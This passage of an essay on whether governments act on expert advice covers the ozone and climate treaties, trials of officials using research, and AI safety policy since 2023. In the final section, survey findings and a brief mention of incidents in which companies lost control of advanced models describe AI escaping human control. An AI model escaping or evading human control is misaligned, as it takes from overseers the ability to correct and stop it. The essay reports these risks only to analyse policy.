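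Scientists have found other problems by measuring the air instead of relying on governments' reports. In 2018 they detected unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 discussed a similar mismatch between measured and reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and asked for more analysis. They agreed on $695 million for the fund that helps poorer countries, more than half of it new money. But they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, as the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports.

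### Why climate policy has been harder

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess research on climate change. They nominate its authors and approve the summary of each report line by line. They do not approve the ozone assessments this way. In 2004 Haas argued that governments' control over the IPCC had limited its influence, because they could keep unwelcome conclusions out of the summary, which is the part most officials read.

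Robert Watson's career gives some support to this criticism. Watson organised major ozone assessments at NASA in the 1980s and chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002. In 2001 ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether he could be replaced, and the next year the US government backed another candidate, who won. But ExxonMobil wanted him replaced because climate policy threatened its business. If governments and companies try to control the scientists because of cost, making the scientists more independent would remove only one of the obstacles.

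Haas also doubted in 2004 that climate scientists agreed on enough to guide policy, but that doubt is now out of date. The IPCC said in 2007 that human activity had very likely caused most of the recent warming, raised this to extremely likely in 2013, and called human influence on the climate unequivocal in 2021. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about a third higher in 2025 than in 2004. If a lack of consensus had been the main obstacle, emissions should have begun to fall.

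For *‘Neutral’ experts?*, Rietig (2014) interviewed civil servants and politicians from 26 countries, most of them at the UN climate talks. The IPCC's work had brought them closer to agreement on the need to limit warming and adapt to it, but they still interpreted its findings to suit their own aims. Poorer countries thought that those who had caused most of the past warming should pay for stopping it, while richer ones wanted today's large emitters to accept binding cuts as well. More agreement about the physics would not settle who should pay. Rietig also found that experts needed to reach officials before a government had fixed its position, and that some experts got access to draft texts by joining a national delegation.

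Requiring governments to approve its summaries line by line may even have helped the IPCC, since a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. Designers of the new scientific panels on AI face the same choice between independence and official backing.

In 2007 the law professor Cass Sunstein compared the EPA's ozone figures with an economic estimate for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

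| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of the pollution | A few chemical companies' products | Fuel burned in most power stations, vehicles and factories |
| Cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefit to the United States | $3.6 trillion | $12 billion |
| Poorer countries' obligations | The same cuts, ten years later | No binding cuts |

By this estimate, the United States would have lost heavily by joining Kyoto. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that set no emissions limits for poorer countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

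The $12 billion estimate is less reliable than the other figures because much of the harm from carbon dioxide will come decades or centuries from now, and estimates of that harm vary greatly with the discount rate. In 2023 the EPA estimated the harm from one tonne at $120 with a rate of 2.5 per cent and $340 with a rate of 1.5 per cent. Kyoto was also only a first step, and would have achieved little by itself because it left out most of the future growth in emissions. The estimate shows that Kyoto was a bad bargain for the United States, but it doesn't show that preventing climate change would be one.

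### Consensus or cost

HFCs help separate the two explanations a little further. Companies replaced CFCs with HFCs because HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members of the ozone treaty agreed in Kigali to reduce them as well. This was a climate measure based on climate science, but it covered a limited set of products with substitutes within reach. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets and that world production and use peaked in 2023. The fund has approved plans in 91 poorer countries for a total of $174.5 million, a tiny sum by the standards of climate policy.

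Governments found it easier to act on HFCs than on carbon dioxide, even though both warm the planet, just as the United States found it easier to ban CFCs in spray cans than in refrigerators. Both comparisons suggest that cost affects whether governments act. The HFC comparison is weaker evidence because HFCs were regulated under the ozone treaty, which already had trusted experts, a fund and thirty years of cooperation.

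Climate policy has also advanced as clean energy has become cheaper. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision at the UN climate talks in November 2026, puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans. Some projections before the 2015 Paris Agreement exceeded 4°C. The draft credits the agreement with this progress and also mentions the large fall in the cost of renewable energy. Its drafters had an interest in presenting the agreement as a success, and many countries may not carry out their plans.

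But expert advice can affect cost. Partly because of scientists' warnings, Germany and other countries spent years subsidising solar power, and its price then fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. Chinese manufacturers then drove the price down further. DuPont cut its research on CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and revived it when the threat returned. Experts who cannot yet persuade a government to ban something dangerous may be able to persuade it to pay for research on a replacement, which could do more to make a later ban likely than another report confirming the danger.

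On present evidence, cost explains more of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties than scientific consensus does. Neither problem would have led to treaty negotiations without some scientific agreement, but climate scientists reached that level of agreement long ago.

### Whether science can stay separate from politics

Scholars in science studies, who examine how scientists work and gain authority, object to Haas's starting point. They argue that knowledge and politics develop together, rather than experts agreeing first and officials listening afterward. Lidskog and Sundqvist (2015), in *When Does Science Matter?*, use the IPCC to argue that international relations scholars pay too much attention to the formal design of scientific bodies and too little to informal relationships and context.

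According to Litfin, the EPA's analysts did much to shape the debate in the ozone talks by asking how much chlorine would build up in the atmosphere under different policies. Scientists could answer this much more confidently than they could predict ozone loss. The question also made modest cuts look inadequate, because chlorine would keep rising even after a large cut. The calculation was sound, but the analysts who chose the question worked for a regulator and had a policy in mind.

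After 1987 the treaty brought experts and industry even closer together by setting up panels to review the available technology. Many panel members came from companies that used CFCs. Engineers from electronics companies, for instance, helped find ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs. Edward Parson, a historian of the treaty, credits these panels with much of the later tightening of the treaty, because they showed governments which uses could end and how soon. Experts kept apart from industry would have known less about this.

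Whether experts agree can also depend on where they live. Dunlop describes how European and American experts drew different conclusions from the same evidence about growth hormones in cattle, and how each government used its own experts to justify its policy. On Haas's theory, officials on each side might see their own experts' view as an independent scientific consensus.

These cases weaken Haas's advice to keep science separate from politics until scientists agree, but they do not show that the findings were negotiable. Instruments on aircraft that flew into the ozone hole in 1987 measured high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was low, and the EPA could not have produced that result by choosing which questions to ask. Politics had more influence over which questions scientists studied, how they presented the answers and what counted as enough evidence to act.

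Haas has since moved some way towards the critics. *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics* (Haas 2018) treats scientific authority as something an audience grants. Drawing on other scholars' work, the article lists thirteen reasons why governments might defer to a scientific body, including its reputation, independence, open procedures and fair range of viewpoints. Some of these conflict. For example, a panel that openly reports its disagreements is more transparent but may look less authoritative.

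The longer list is more realistic than the 2004 theory but harder to test. With thirteen criteria, almost any panel will meet some and fail others, so a researcher can afterwards find a reason for its success or failure. Haas also admits that nobody knows how widely governments and other audiences share these criteria.

The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and an outside review criticised the panel's slow response to the error. After 2010, the IPCC set up an executive committee and gave its authors common guidance on describing uncertainty, though they applied it inconsistently. Haas thought in 2018 that attacks on scientific panels like the IPCC might do less damage than people feared, because critics mostly questioned the panels' accuracy and reputation, and the panels still met many of the other criteria for judging them.

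In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The reforms had made the panel more open and professional, but they did little to protect it from a government that opposed the policies the panel's findings supported. In November, scientists at NOAA, an agency of the same government, said that international cooperation had kept that year's ozone hole from growing even larger. By then the ozone treaty required very little of the United States that it had not already done.

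## Experiments on whether officials act on research

In the cases so far, from atomic control to the ozone treaty, it is hard to know what governments would have done without the experts. Experiments can answer that question for smaller decisions. Researchers brief some officials, chosen at random, and later compare their actions with those of the other officials.

Random assignment matters because officials who use research differ from those who don't. US federal bills on behavioural health that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not, according to the *Issues in Science and Technology* article *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*. The evidence may have helped, but offices with large, skilled staffs may be better at both finding research and passing bills. If offices are chosen at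 random to receive research, well-staffed ones should be about equally common among those that receive it and those that don't, so staffing is unlikely to explain a later difference between the two groups.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) first tested whether officials want research and believe it. The researchers recruited 764 Brazilian officials, about half of them mayors, and asked each to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. Each official also received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a study of such a programme had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates about 30 per cent of the way towards it, though roughly a quarter did not change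 theirs.

The officials trusted large studies more than small ones, but by less than the difference in sample size justified. If sample size were all that mattered, they should have given an American study of 4,667 participants about 38 times as much weight, relative to their earlier beliefs, as a Michigan study of 123, but they gave it about five times as much.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Several trials had found that such letters work. Interviewers telephoned the towns 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32 per cent of the towns whose mayors were not invited were using reminders, and attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage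 points.

The 10-point figure applies to the mayors who attended, who were only 38 per cent of those invited. Across all invited mayors, the gain was about 4 points, or one extra town for about every 25 invitations. The effect on those who attended is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

Knowledge spread from the mayors who attended to their tax officials, who also gave more accurate estimates of how well reminder letters work. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the research findings persuaded the mayors or whether a plain recommendation would have worked as well. They also did not measure whether people paid more tax. Reminder letters are an easy policy to promote, because they cost little, offend few people and bring in money that a mayor can spend.

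### Whether officials read evidence correctly

An official who wants research may still misread it. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville surveyed about 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Respondents estimated the effects of programmes such as school meals, then estimated them again after seeing new results.

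Before seeing any results, the policymakers expected larger benefits than the researchers did and were more certain of their estimates, although they knew less about the programmes. All three groups made similar mistakes when they saw the results. They reacted more strongly when results were better than expected than when they were worse, and they paid too little attention to margins of error. Vivalt and Coville calculated that the range in which people placed the true effect was 31 per cent narrower than it should have been.

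If officials treat warnings in the same way, they will react too little to news that a danger is greater than they thought and too much to reassurance. That is a guess, because the bad news in this experiment was only that a programme worked less well than people had hoped. Hjort and colleagues also found no bias towards good news among the Brazilian officials.

Officials' neglect of margins of error is a more direct problem for experts on catastrophic risk, whose estimates can differ by a factor of a million. An official may treat a rough guess as a measurement, then feel misled when another expert gives a very different number. People in Vivalt and Coville's experiments interpreted results better when they saw the sample size instead of a margin of error. This would not help with a forecast of nuclear war, which has no sample size.

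### Matching researchers with Congress

Most officials never attend a session on research, so another approach is to ask them what they want to know. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a 2019 trial of this approach with 96 congressional offices. The project's staff asked randomly chosen offices about their plans for child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who knew the subject. The researchers answered questions and did not lobby. The other offices received publicly available research summaries.

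Over the next six months, the matched offices were about 23 per cent more likely than the others to introduce a bill that referred to research. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so the matching seems to have changed what the bills contained. Staff in the matched offices also rated research 7 per cent more valuable for understanding an issue than staff in the other offices did, but no more valuable for deciding what to do about it.

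Crowley and colleagues also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to ordinary training materials. Researchers given only the materials had less contact with policymakers as the trial went on, while those in the programme had about as much as before. A programme like this may therefore help by keeping scientists from giving up on contact with policymakers.

The trial did not show that more laws passed or that any child was better off. A bill that merely called for a new study could also count as using research. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) found that congressional staff most often use science to support positions their office already holds. A matched office may therefore have learned only to defend an old idea with better citations. Crowley and Scott had also developed the matching programme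 themselves, so there is good reason for other researchers to repeat the trial.

### What legislators open and repeat

Several teams have tested email as a less expensive alternative to meetings. During the pandemic, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, emailed researchers' fact sheets to randomly chosen members of state health committees. Over the year, these legislators wrote 24 per cent more social media posts about Covid-19 that used research language than legislators who did not get the emails. They used more technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, but wrote 31 per cent fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. Posts are easy to count, but they don't show whether the emails changed how legislators voted.

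Other trials tested what gets legislators to read a message. In four quick experiments described in Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022), putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and writing to members of the relevant committee most often helped. How common the problem was in the legislator's state made little difference. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested adding economic evidence and local data to emails about childhood trauma. The effects differed by party, so a message that works for one legislator may do little for another.

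Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran an email trial on AI policy with more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They worked with a think tank and sent the emails in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. Some offices received expert information and others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. A comparison group received only a description of the think tank. Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked a link or signed up for an online seminar.

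Expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws responded more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), by the same researchers, points out that the legislatures that most need outside information may therefore be the hardest to reach.

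None of the messages concerned human extinction or any other catastrophe, and the senders asked for almost nothing. The trial tested whether legislators noticed the subject. Of the four stages a warning must pass, this is the easiest for an advocate to influence and the furthest from a change in policy.

### Why cities drop what works

Officials often fail to act even on research they helped carry out. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a small change to a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. City staff had helped design the changes, lawyers had approved them, and the scientists had reported the results in plain language. The cities kept using the new version after only 27 per cent of the trials.

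| Trials in which | Share the city adopted |
|---|---|
| The change seemed to make things worse | 25% |
| The change seemed to help, but chance could explain it | 25% |
| The change helped by a statistically significant amount | 30% |
| The city's contact person had since left | 19% |
| The contact person still worked there | 33% |
| The city had created a new letter or email for the trial | 12% |
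| The city had altered a letter or email it already sent | 67% |

Whether the city already sent the letter mattered most, and the strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. If the city already sent it, someone had the job of posting it and only had to change the wording. After trials of new letters, cities usually sent nothing. The gap between existing and new letters was just as large for email, so printing costs do not explain it. DellaVigna and colleagues also found the gap between departments of the same city, so differences in how well cities are run do not fully explain it either.

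The study did not randomly assign cities to alter old letters or create new ones, and departments may already have been writing to people about the issues they cared about most. But the gap between the two did not shrink after adjustment for other features of the trials. Researchers and behavioural specialists predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. When asked what would help most, city employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

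This is discouraging for anyone proposing a new programme against a danger that no agency handles, but it also suggests adding to programmes that already exist. A health department that already tests sewage for polio could add other pathogens more easily than it could set up a new monitoring service, and a government that already rehearses for floods could devote one of its exercises to a pandemic. Such additions would be modest, but staff would probably still be doing them five years later.

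### Neutral advice compared with advocacy

If officials discount what advocates tell them, scientists who campaign for a policy may lose some of their credibility. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether officials do this. In 2016, members of a southern US state legislature received briefings on veterans' bills from either a disabled veteran who campaigned on the issue or a staff member of the legislature's own veterans' caucus. Both gave the same information in person. The researchers randomly chose which legislators each one met and which four of 16 bills they discussed.

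Legislators publicly backed 16.3 per cent of the bills when nobody had briefed them, 13.5 per cent after hearing from the campaigner and 26.7 per cent after hearing from the staff member. By chance, however, the staff member had discussed more of the bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this reduces the staff member's estimated effect from 10 percentage points to 4, with a margin of error from about −2 to 10. The campaigner's estimated effect was −1.2 points, and neither effect is distinguishable from zero. These results are too weak to support Camp and colleagues' conclusion that the staff member was influential and the campaigner was not.

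The trial also had only one person in each role, so any difference between the roles could be due to personality. The staff member was not fully neutral, because the caucus existed to take an interest in veterans.

Better evidence for neutral briefings comes from the year before, when Adam Zelizer, one of the three researchers, worked for the same caucus as an unpaid intern. He gave legislators a one-page report on each of four bills and discussed it with them for about 15 minutes. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) reports that one extra legislator came out in support of a bill for about every 20 he briefed on it. Combining both years, he found that the effect on legislators who shared an office with someone who had been briefed was about 60 per cent as large as the effect on those briefed directly.

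Legislators also follow colleagues who know a subject. Christian Fong, interviewed in the same programme, studied members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session, when little else was changing. Colleagues who often supported the new member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session. An expert who convinces one trusted committee member may therefore influence several others.

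The remaining evidence on advocates is mixed. In three further trials by Camp and colleagues, college lobbyists emailed a summary of the case for education funding to about 200 legislators in a northern state. The summaries did not make legislators more likely to post their support online, but so few legislators in any group posted that the trials could easily have missed a small effect. Camp and colleagues also review research in which lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points, but only when lobbyists took the staff to dinner, not when they met them at the capitol. Another trial found some evidence that phone calls from constituents worked better than calls from an interest group. Advocates may influence officials more through personal relationships and pressure than through information.

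Legislators say they would like more neutral advice. All those interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* favoured more support for independent research agencies, and one wished that academics would contact them more often. These answers may not reflect what legislators actually prefer, since few politicians would tell an interviewer that they prefer lobbyists.

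On present evidence, a neutral adviser probably has some advantage in explaining an existing bill, but that advantage may not extend to getting a neglected danger onto the agenda. The researchers in Crowley's trial answered questions that congressional offices had chosen to ask, and Zelizer briefed legislators on bills that someone else had written. If no official is asking about a danger, someone has to raise it uninvited, and that person will soon look like an advocate. None of these trials tested advocates at this early stage, when Camp and colleagues think lobbying may matter most.

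### How far the results carry over

These trials mostly involved cheap and uncontroversial policies, so they make officials look easier to persuade than they would be on an expensive or controversial one. Suppose a mayor thinks a reminder letter would cost $10,000 and bring in $9,000. A study showing that it would bring in $12,000 is enough to change the decision. Suppose instead that a legislator expects an AI safety law to lose five times as much political support as it would gain. The legislator would still vote no after a briefing that doubled the expected gain in support, even though that briefing would be far more persuasive than the one in Brazil.

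Opposition also changes the result. In the Brazilian experiment, no opposing group was paying experts to tell mayors that reminder letters don't work. Zelizer warns that a briefing on a prominent, disputed issue would probably spread much less from one legislator to another, because legislators already know more about such issues. The briefing itself may have less effect for the same reason. AI policy may be becoming such an issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, notes that US AI policy at first appeared to have bipartisan support, but that later events have put this in doubt.

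A town can see within months whether its letters bring in money, but a government may never learn whether it prevented a pandemic. This lack of early feedback may matter less than it seems to, because the cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied had clear results from their own residents and mostly ignored them. Good results did not keep a policy going when nobody had the job of continuing it. For catastrophic risks, the lack of feedback probably does more harm earlier, when experts can offer only their own judgement instead of trial results like those the mayors saw.

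The results apply best to small, technical decisions that few people contest. Nixon's 1970 decision on toxin weapons was one. Like Zelizer's briefings, Matthew Meselson's paper on it was short, well timed and from someone officials trusted. Many useful measures against catastrophe, such as rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, are of this kind. The results apply least well to agreements between rival states, because in no trial did officials have a reason to fear what a competitor would do if they followed the advice.

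Researchers could run better trials through forums that brief legislators. In September 2025 Princeton researchers launched one to give state legislators neutral information about AI. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, contrasts this with what legislators hear from industry lobbyists and campaign groups. If more legislators applied to such a forum than it could take, the organisers could choose participants by lottery and follow all applicants' votes for two years. They could also have several neutral experts and several open advocates give the same briefing, which would avoid the main weakness of the veterans' trial.

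There are too few national governments for this method to reliably detect small effects. A trial would need about 2,200 governments in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 4-point rise in adoption, like the one the invitations produced in Brazil. Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, but the world has only about 200 countries, and very few of them could build a nuclear arsenal or the most advanced AI.

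## Expert warnings about advanced AI since 2023

Few governments oversee the most advanced AI, so the evidence on whether they heed warnings about it comes from a handful of recent episodes, most of them unfinished. The table places each episode on the four-step scale used for the earlier cases: attention, official statements, binding rules, and changed behaviour.

| Episode | What governments did | Highest step |
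|---|---|---|
| Open letters, spring 2023 | Met some of the signatories | Attention |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration | Official statement |
| President Biden's order, October 2023 | Made companies report on their largest models | Binding rule, revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it | Just short of a binding rule |
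| California's SB 53, 2025 | Made companies publish safety plans | Binding rule |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Set similar duties | Binding rule, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Regulated the most capable models and high-risk uses | Binding rule, partly postponed |
| White House accord, October 2026 | Reached an accord with six companies | Official statement |
| "Manchester Compact", November 2026 | British prime minister proposed it | Official statement |

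### The letters of 2023 and the first summit

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

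That May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, along with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement didn't call for any particular policy, which helps explain how people who disagreed about policy could all sign it.

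Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the three company heads a few days before the second statement appeared. Two weeks after the meeting, he announced a global summit. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, countries including the United States and China signed a declaration saying the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test new models.

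The timing and wording of the declaration suggest that the warnings mattered. But ChatGPT had already made AI famous, and Sunak wanted Britain to become a centre of the industry. The scientists' influence is also hard to separate from that of the companies, whose leaders had signed the same statement and had better access to the prime minister.

The British institute outlasted the publicity. It hired researchers who could test models themselves, so ministers no longer had to rely entirely on the companies' own accounts of them. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 and has remained in place through two changes of prime minister.

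### A federal rule that lasted less than fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than the summit. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government and share its safety test results. Biden had consulted scientists and company heads that year. Films can also make an event that has never happened easier to imagine, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain.

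Technology investors such as Marc Andreessen opposed the order, and the Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal it. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. In June the administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name.

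An election had changed who was in office and whose advice they wanted. Biden had issued the order without a vote in Congress, so Trump could revoke it the same way. The scientific case, however, had not weakened. Nine days after the revocation, about 100 experts led by Bengio published the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Sunak's summit had commissioned.

Federal policy has since moved back a little. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the administration restricted Fable, a new Anthropic model, in June 2026 and had lifted the restrictions by early July. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September, and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October. Unlike most of the other measures, the restrictions on Fable changed what a company could do with its product, but they lasted only a few weeks.

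### Two California bills and one governor

California offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote two AI safety bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
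| Largest fine for a first violation | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |
| Anthropic's position | Lukewarm | In favour |

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the first bill, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell wrote in support. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did several Democratic members of Congress and some prominent computer scientists, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

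Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of what the state should do. Their June 2025 report recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. SB 53 has a clearer documented link to expert advice than any other AI law.

The link is weaker evidence of the experts' influence than it looks. Newsom chose them after he had made his objections public, and one of them had opposed the first bill. They may have persuaded him, or may have given him a respectable reason to accept a law he would have accepted anyway. The same problem arises with the ozone treaty, where governments gave scientists independence partly because they already wanted to act.

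The second bill, SB 53, also required much less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had already promised to publish safety plans, so for the largest developers the bill mostly turned a promise into an obligation. Both bills had the same state, governor and sponsor, and the scientists who wanted regulation were no more numerous or certain than before. The simplest explanation for the different outcome is that the second bill cost companies less. Lower cost is also the simplest explanation for why the United States banned CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators.

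New York followed a similar path. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept one stricter rule, which gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

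Opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them nationally. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to the campaign group Encode AI. Fiefia kept defending AI safety rules in public and still won his race for the state senate.

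### Europe postpones the rules for everyday uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Makers of those models must assess and reduce risks, including catastrophic ones. The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

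In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies pressed for the delay, asking for a two-year pause. The European Commission accepted that the technical standards that companies needed were running late. Civil rights groups objected that the delay would leave people unprotected from biased or faulty systems for longer.

This postponement did not cover the rules for the most capable models, which experts directly helped shape. Bengio was one of the independent specialists who chaired the drafting of a code of practice explaining how companies could comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Here the scientists were influential because officials had already passed a law and needed help applying it. Experts have usually done best at narrow, technical tasks like this.

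### What security officials and legislators think

Officials who act cautiously in public may still be worried in private. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Its 70 questions, in five sections, covered subjects including cybersecurity, military uses of AI and weapons of mass destruction.

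The typical respondent's best guess was that AI would match human abilities in general by 2032. A third expected AI to escape human control irreversibly within ten years. Forty per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Sixty-one per cent put the probability of such a catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI.

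If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample thought the chance was below 5 per cent and still too high. This comes closer than most evidence to showing neglect in the strict sense, because it measures the risk against the officials' own tolerance. However, these officials do not set the country's policy, and many have retired. An official who thinks the risk is too high may also believe that stopping alone would only give China the lead, in which case the problem would be a security dilemma rather than neglect.

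The sample is a reason for caution. The institute's announcement gives numbers only for the specialist sections, which 42 cybersecurity experts, 42 nuclear and weapons experts, and 25 chemical and biological experts completed. The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey, and people who already worry about AI may have been more willing to answer 70 questions about it. However, the survey closed before a series of incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, expects those incidents would have changed the answers.

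In an anonymous survey, 93 per cent of the cybersecurity experts favoured mandatory rules to reduce AI risks in their field. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that this agreement has not led to broad public calls for regulation. Respondents also complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and depended on companies for information. Such an official may be worried about AI but unable to tell which remedy would work.

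The best-known figures on legislators come from ControlAI, a campaign group trying to persuade them. Its leader, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote one of the plans for banning superintelligence. In May 2025, ControlAI reported that it had briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliament and devolved legislatures, and that very few were up to date on AI. By December, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

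ControlAI collected these results itself and had no comparison group. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who decline, and some would have backed the campaign without a briefing. Signing a statement is much easier than voting for a law that the industry opposes. ControlAI could better measure the effect of its briefings by first briefing a random half of the legislators who agree to meet, then comparing what the two halves do before briefing the rest.

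### How disagreement weakens a warning

Governor Newsom could find eminent computer scientists on both sides of SB 1047, and a 2022 forecasting tournament had already shown that argument does little to narrow such disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts on catastrophic risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. For four months they estimated risks to humanity, read one another's reasoning and competed for prizes. In the results, published in 2023, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

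In a follow-up, the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate was 20 per cent and the other group's was 0.12 per cent. The two groups were hardly closer than when they started.

Later events have not shown which group in the tournament to trust about extinction. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the institute found that people who made better short-term forecasts did not hold noticeably different views about the long-term danger.

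More recent groups of experts are also divided. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of more than 300 AI specialists. In the first results, from late 2025, the average member gave a 23 per cent chance to very rapid progress by 2030, with AI doing years of research in days or weeks. The institute also worked on the survey of security officials, in which 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

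An official can reasonably discount a warning that other experts reject. In the earlier example, one group's warning raised the probability of a real danger from 2 to 16 per cent. If a second, equally accurate group examined the evidence and raised no alarm, the probability would fall back to 2 per cent.

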